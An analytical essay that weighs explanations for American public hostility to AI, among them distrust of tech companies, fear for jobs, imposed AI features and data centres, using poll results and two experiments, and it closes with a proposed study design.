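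- The companies selling AI told people it would do terrible things. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Krugman thinks executives made such predictions to impress investors and to scare businesses into buying.
- Employers and companies such as Google push AI on people who didn't ask for it.
- Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, use a great deal of land, electricity and water.
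- Technology companies had lost the public's trust before AI arrived.
- People associate AI with a few very rich men and expect it to make them richer.

In May, in a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the hostility on lingering anger at social media companies, negative news coverage, and "doomers" who spread worst-case scenarios. He wants the industry to explain better why AI is good for the country. Sarah Myers West rejects the idea that the industry has a public relations problem. She told CNBC that many people don't want the future that the heads of AI companies describe. In the excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, she argues that opinion will improve only if companies deal with what the public wants.

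Krugman and Lehane agree that distrust of older technology companies is one of several causes of hostility to AI, though neither estimates how much it contributes. Lehane and West disagree about whether people are reacting to what they hear about AI or to what companies are doing with it.

### The reasons people give

The worries people report about AI depend on how pollsters ask. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov show a list of 20 possible harms to 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), voters described in their own words how they expected AI to change things. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports the reasons people gave, also in their own words, for rating AI's risks as high. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll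 on people's single biggest concern. The table also includes the October ABC News poll, in which people rated several risks one by one.

| Survey | Form of the question | Most common answer | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | List of 20 harms | Job loss (64%) | First |
| ABC News | Separate rating of each risk | Hacking of secure computer systems (73%) | 65% |
| Change Research | Own words, about the next five years | Job loss and concentrated wealth (about 20%) | First |
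| Pew Research Center | Own words, about risks to society | Loss of human abilities and connections (27%) | Not among the four reasons Pew highlights |
| RealClearPolling | One biggest concern | Higher electricity costs (29%) | 21% |

A list of harms produces high figures because it reminds people of some they might not have thought of. Anthropic also counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The poll on people's biggest concern also included questions about data centres that raise energy bills, which may have made respondents think of electricity.

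These rankings can't show how distrust of companies compares with fear for jobs. Anthropic asked about trust separately and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%). But these figures can't be compared with ratings of worry. Pew Research Center gave people who don't use chatbots five possible reasons for not using them. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and privacy and accuracy came next. Distrust of the companies wasn't one of the five, though it could easily be a reason for concern about privacy.

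Companies come up more often when people are asked about remedies. Anthropic's respondents chose up to three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. The most common choice was making AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% chose, followed by putting safety before growth, which 44% chose. Only 27% chose slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Many people who say they fear job loss or misinformation may therefore hold the companies responsible.

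People don't always know why they dislike AI. Someone who has long resented large technology companies may tell a pollster that they dislike AI because it threatens jobs, since that is the objection they hear most often.

### Fear for jobs

Gallup found in May 2026 that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. McClain and Park also found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% to 71% in two years.

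Many people expect AI to reduce jobs without being hostile to it. In Gallup's survey, 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, and at least another 40% expected fewer jobs but didn't think AI did more harm than good. The two opinions haven't always moved together. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points, while the share who expected fewer jobs fell only two. In 2026 they rose by eight and six points respectively, so fear for jobs explains the recent turn against AI better than it explains the earlier improvement.

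The groups most worried about job loss aren't always the most hostile to AI. In Anthropic's survey, worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with no more than a high school education, although more educated people tend to view AI more favourably overall. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Using AI may reduce this worry, or people who worry less may be more likely to use AI. The same uncertainty applies to users' more favourable view of AI in general.

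In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Some 78% thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share thought they wanted to give themselves more power. Slightly fewer thought they wanted scientific and medical advances (71%) or to make tasks easier (68%). At least 49% therefore thought the companies wanted both more power and medical progress. Many Americans evidently don't think the companies are wholly bad, but expect them to put people out of work on purpose. That belief involves both distrust of companies and fear for jobs, so an analyst couldn't sensibly count it as only one of them.

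Answers to the same question give some support to Krugman's point about wealth and power. Three-quarters of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought AI companies wanted more power. Worry about inequality is more partisan. In the ABC News poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, though richer and poorer people gave similar answers.

### Did the warnings cause the fear?

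Lehane's "doomers" can't be the main cause of hostility to AI if people mostly worry about things other than catastrophe. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, about half the share who saw a high risk to jobs. AI going out of control came last among Anthropic's 20 harms, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. These are large minorities for such extreme fears, but most people who dislike AI seem to have more ordinary reasons.

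Krugman's explanation fits better because executives' warnings about jobs match one of the public's most common fears, but that fear is older than Amodei's prediction. In a 2021 survey reported by Pew Research Center (2022), people who were more concerned than excited about AI already mentioned lost jobs, along with privacy, machines surpassing human skills and a loss of human connection. In the years before 2025, Gallup found that 75% expected fewer jobs. Amodei's warning may have contributed to the six-point rise since then.

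Companies can't easily fix this by changing what they say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI to search and to write better emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve every day and thinks it could cure cancer or destroy humankind. AI companies have to explain both experiences, and Axios thinks almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious. An experiment could test Krugman's explanation by showing readers the same forecast of job losses, attributed to an AI executive for some and to an academic economist for others.

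As for negative coverage, the Dutch survey that followed opinions of ChatGPT over time found no effect from the news people had seen.

### AI that people didn't ask for

In June 2025, 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). 61% wanted more control over how it was used, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Several of Change Research's respondents complained that AI was forced on them, and one had switched search engines and email providers to avoid it.

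The age pattern in 2025 fits this explanation. The share of people who felt they had little or no control rose with each age group, from 42% of those under 30 to 74% of those 65 and over, as did concern about AI. But a lack of control can't explain why women are warier of AI than men, because men and women were equally likely (57%) to feel they had little or none.

Resentment of imposed AI use also overlaps with distrust of platforms. When Google puts AI answers above its search results, it changes a service people already relied on, much as Facebook did when it filled its feed with adverts. Someone who resents this may be angry at AI, at Google, or at both.

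Google's reputation doesn't seem to have suffered much. Change Research found a net favourability of +13 for Google among voters in February 2026, the highest of any technology company in the poll. Facebook had −10, X −23, and TikTok and OpenAI −31 each, though OpenAI's product ChatGPT had −11. Respondents to the Marquette poll in June had less confidence in Facebook than in AI companies, so the order depends on the question. Still, OpenAI's lower rating than Facebook's in the Change Research poll would be odd if people disliked OpenAI mainly because it reminded them of Facebook.

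### Data centres

ABC News reported that in October 2026 about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports much more support in a May poll, in which 38% of voters favoured a data centre near their home and 34% opposed one. That poll was run by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. The firm's ties to AI labs are a reason for caution, but differences in wording could also account for much of the gap.

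The Wall Street Journal article reported that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth about $156 billion in 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members a week after they approved a $6 billion data centre. About 360,000 Americans had joined Facebook groups against data centres, roughly four times as many as in December.

Data centres can explain little of the 2023 jump in concern about AI, which came well before this movement took off. They better explain the 2026 decline in Gallup's figures. Associated Press' *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026) reported in September that worry about AI's environmental impact was rising too. Democrats and Republicans share this worry. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, they differed by 13 points on AI's environmental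 impact, a smaller gap than for any other industry covered.

Opposition to data centres may also result from hostility to AI. If people objected mainly to noise, traffic or lost farmland, those who live near a data centre should be the most opposed. Milltown found that only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home, but the figure for supporters may be just as low. Pew made a better comparison in April and, as Axios reports, found that living near an existing or planned data centre made little difference to people's views. But a data centre can raise electricity prices across a whole region, so people who don't live near one can still have a practical objection.

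In Milltown's poll, 49% of voters wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, while 34% opposed having one near their home. At least 15% therefore wanted a pause without opposing a local project. Axios suggests that a pause could force companies and politicians to answer questions about costs, water and who benefits. If so, some voters might accept data centres on terms they could rely on.

### An experiment on AI's environmental effects

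Unlike polls, experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental harm, a text about its environmental benefits, or nothing. The first group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. The second read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each text changed the average response compared with reading nothing.

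| Opinion | Text about harm | Text about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | +1.8* |
| AI will be good for my own life | −5.7 | +3.3* |
| AI will be good for my work | −5.7 | −2.3* |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | +5.4 | −4.2* |
| I will use chatbots more | −9.3 | −0.6* |

\* Not statistically reliable.

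A text that raised only a worry about electricity, without mentioning any wrongdoing by platforms, lowered people's opinion of what AI would do for humanity. The drop was modest, about 5% of the scale's full range, and nobody knows whether it lasted. People's opinions of what AI would do for their own lives and work fell less, and those drops disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues stopped adjusting for participants' characteristics.

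Good news didn't have the same wider effect, which is discouraging for Lehane, who hopes to win people over by making a better case. But the favourable text was only about buildings, and one about medicine might have done more. Citing a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

The experiment doesn't entirely rule out distrust of companies as a cause. The text about harm mentioned ChatGPT and Google, while the favourable text named neither, so some readers may have reacted partly to the names. Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure trust in technology companies, and they recommend that future studies examine how that trust interacts with such messages.

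### An experiment on news about AI advances

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested whether people trust an advance less when it involves AI. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative US panel each read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI: the GPT models behind ChatGPT, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The others read about how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

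People trusted the AI advance less in every case, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. Participants also rated how afraid and excited each text made them, how much it could benefit humanity, and how well they understood it. The table shows what share of each gap in trust was associated with these ratings.

| Share of the gap linked to | Language | Medicine | Dating |
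|---|---|---|---|
| More fear | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Less excitement | 13% | 48% | 16% |
| Less expected benefit | 10% | 33% | 27% |
| Less understanding | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| None of these | 54% | 10% | 36% |

Fear accounted for a fairly small part of the gap everywhere. A lack of excitement or expected benefit seems to have put people off at least as much, which fits West's view that many of them don't want what companies are offering. The share of the gap linked to each feeling is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned the texts but not the feelings. Someone may call an advance useless because they distrust it.

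The paired texts also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. A romance with a chatbot is a product that some people find sad or creepy, while a finding about brain chemistry doesn't require anyone to do anything. Both of the large gaps involved commercial chatbots, and the small one involved a medical algorithm, so distrust of companies could have contributed to the pattern. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no question about companies. It also had no group that read nothing, so the results show only that people trusted these AI advances less than the other discoveries, not that news about AI lowers trust.

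Women reacted more strongly than men to whether an advance involved AI. The difference between their trust in advances with and without AI was larger than men's by 0.34 standard deviations for language, 0.32 for medicine and 0.17 for dating. This is further evidence that women's greater wariness is related to AI itself or its uses.

### How distrust can make other fears worse

Distrust of companies can also add to hostility to AI by strengthening fears about jobs or electricity. According to the Wall Street Journal, large technology companies have promised to pay more for the electricity their data centres use. How much this promise reassures people depends on whether they believe it.

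Suppose a woman hears of plans for a data centre in her town. She thinks her electricity bill has a 70% chance of rising if the company doesn't cover the costs, and a 20% chance if it does. The company promises to cover them, and she is 80% sure it will keep its word. She therefore puts the chance of a higher bill at

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%.

Her neighbour agrees with her about everything except the company. He remembers what Facebook said about privacy and gives this company only a 20% chance of keeping its word. He puts the chance of a higher bill at

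0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%.

If distrust of Facebook has doubled a man's estimate of the risk that a nearby data centre will raise his electricity bills, he will still truthfully tell a pollster that he opposes it because of the bills. The poll results won't show his distrust of Facebook.

The example also shows why nobody can divide hostility to AI into shares that add up to 100%. The neighbour's estimate would fall by half if he trusted the company as much as the woman does, and to zero if the data centre couldn't affect anyone's bill. Distrust therefore accounts for half of his fear and electricity for all of it, which adds up to 150%.

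Fears about jobs could work the same way. A worker who trusts her employer may believe its assurance that AI will only take over the dull parts of her job, while a worker who doesn't may take that assurance as a sign of coming layoffs. People who distrust AI companies may still believe their executives' warnings. Someone who thinks these companies want to replace workers has good reason to believe Amodei when he predicts that many will lose their jobs.

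There is little direct evidence that distrust makes other fears about AI more credible. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that people with those doubts were especially likely to expect job losses. This fits the idea, but the doubts concern the government, not companies, and party explains some of the link. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have these doubts (80% to 47%) and to expect job losses (74% to 56%). Differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents would by themselves make doubters about five points more likely than others to expect job losses.

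A study that tested the idea properly could work like this:

1. Researchers measure people's trust in platform companies, AI developers and institutions in general, several weeks in advance so that the questions don't act as a reminder.
2. They randomly assign people to read about a promise that a social media company broke or about something unrelated.
3. Everyone then reads about a planned data centre. Some also read that its owner promises to cover any rise in electricity bills, and others that it has signed an enforceable contract to do so.
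4. Participants rate how likely the company is to pay, how likely their bills are to rise and whether they support the project.

If distrust of platforms makes other fears more credible, the story about the broken promise should make people doubt the owner's promise and expect higher bills. The story should have much less effect when there is an enforceable contract. If it lowers support by the same amount whether or not the owner has promised anything, distrust is affecting support in some other way, perhaps through a general dislike of technology companies.

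The study would have to be large, because finding out whether the promise reassures one group of readers less than another takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the promise on everyone. Brodeur and colleagues' data could provide a cheaper first check, because participants rated their trust in social media before they read about AI's electricity use. These ratings measure trust in social media as a source of information, not trust in the companies behind it, but they would show whether people who distrust social media reacted more strongly to what they read.
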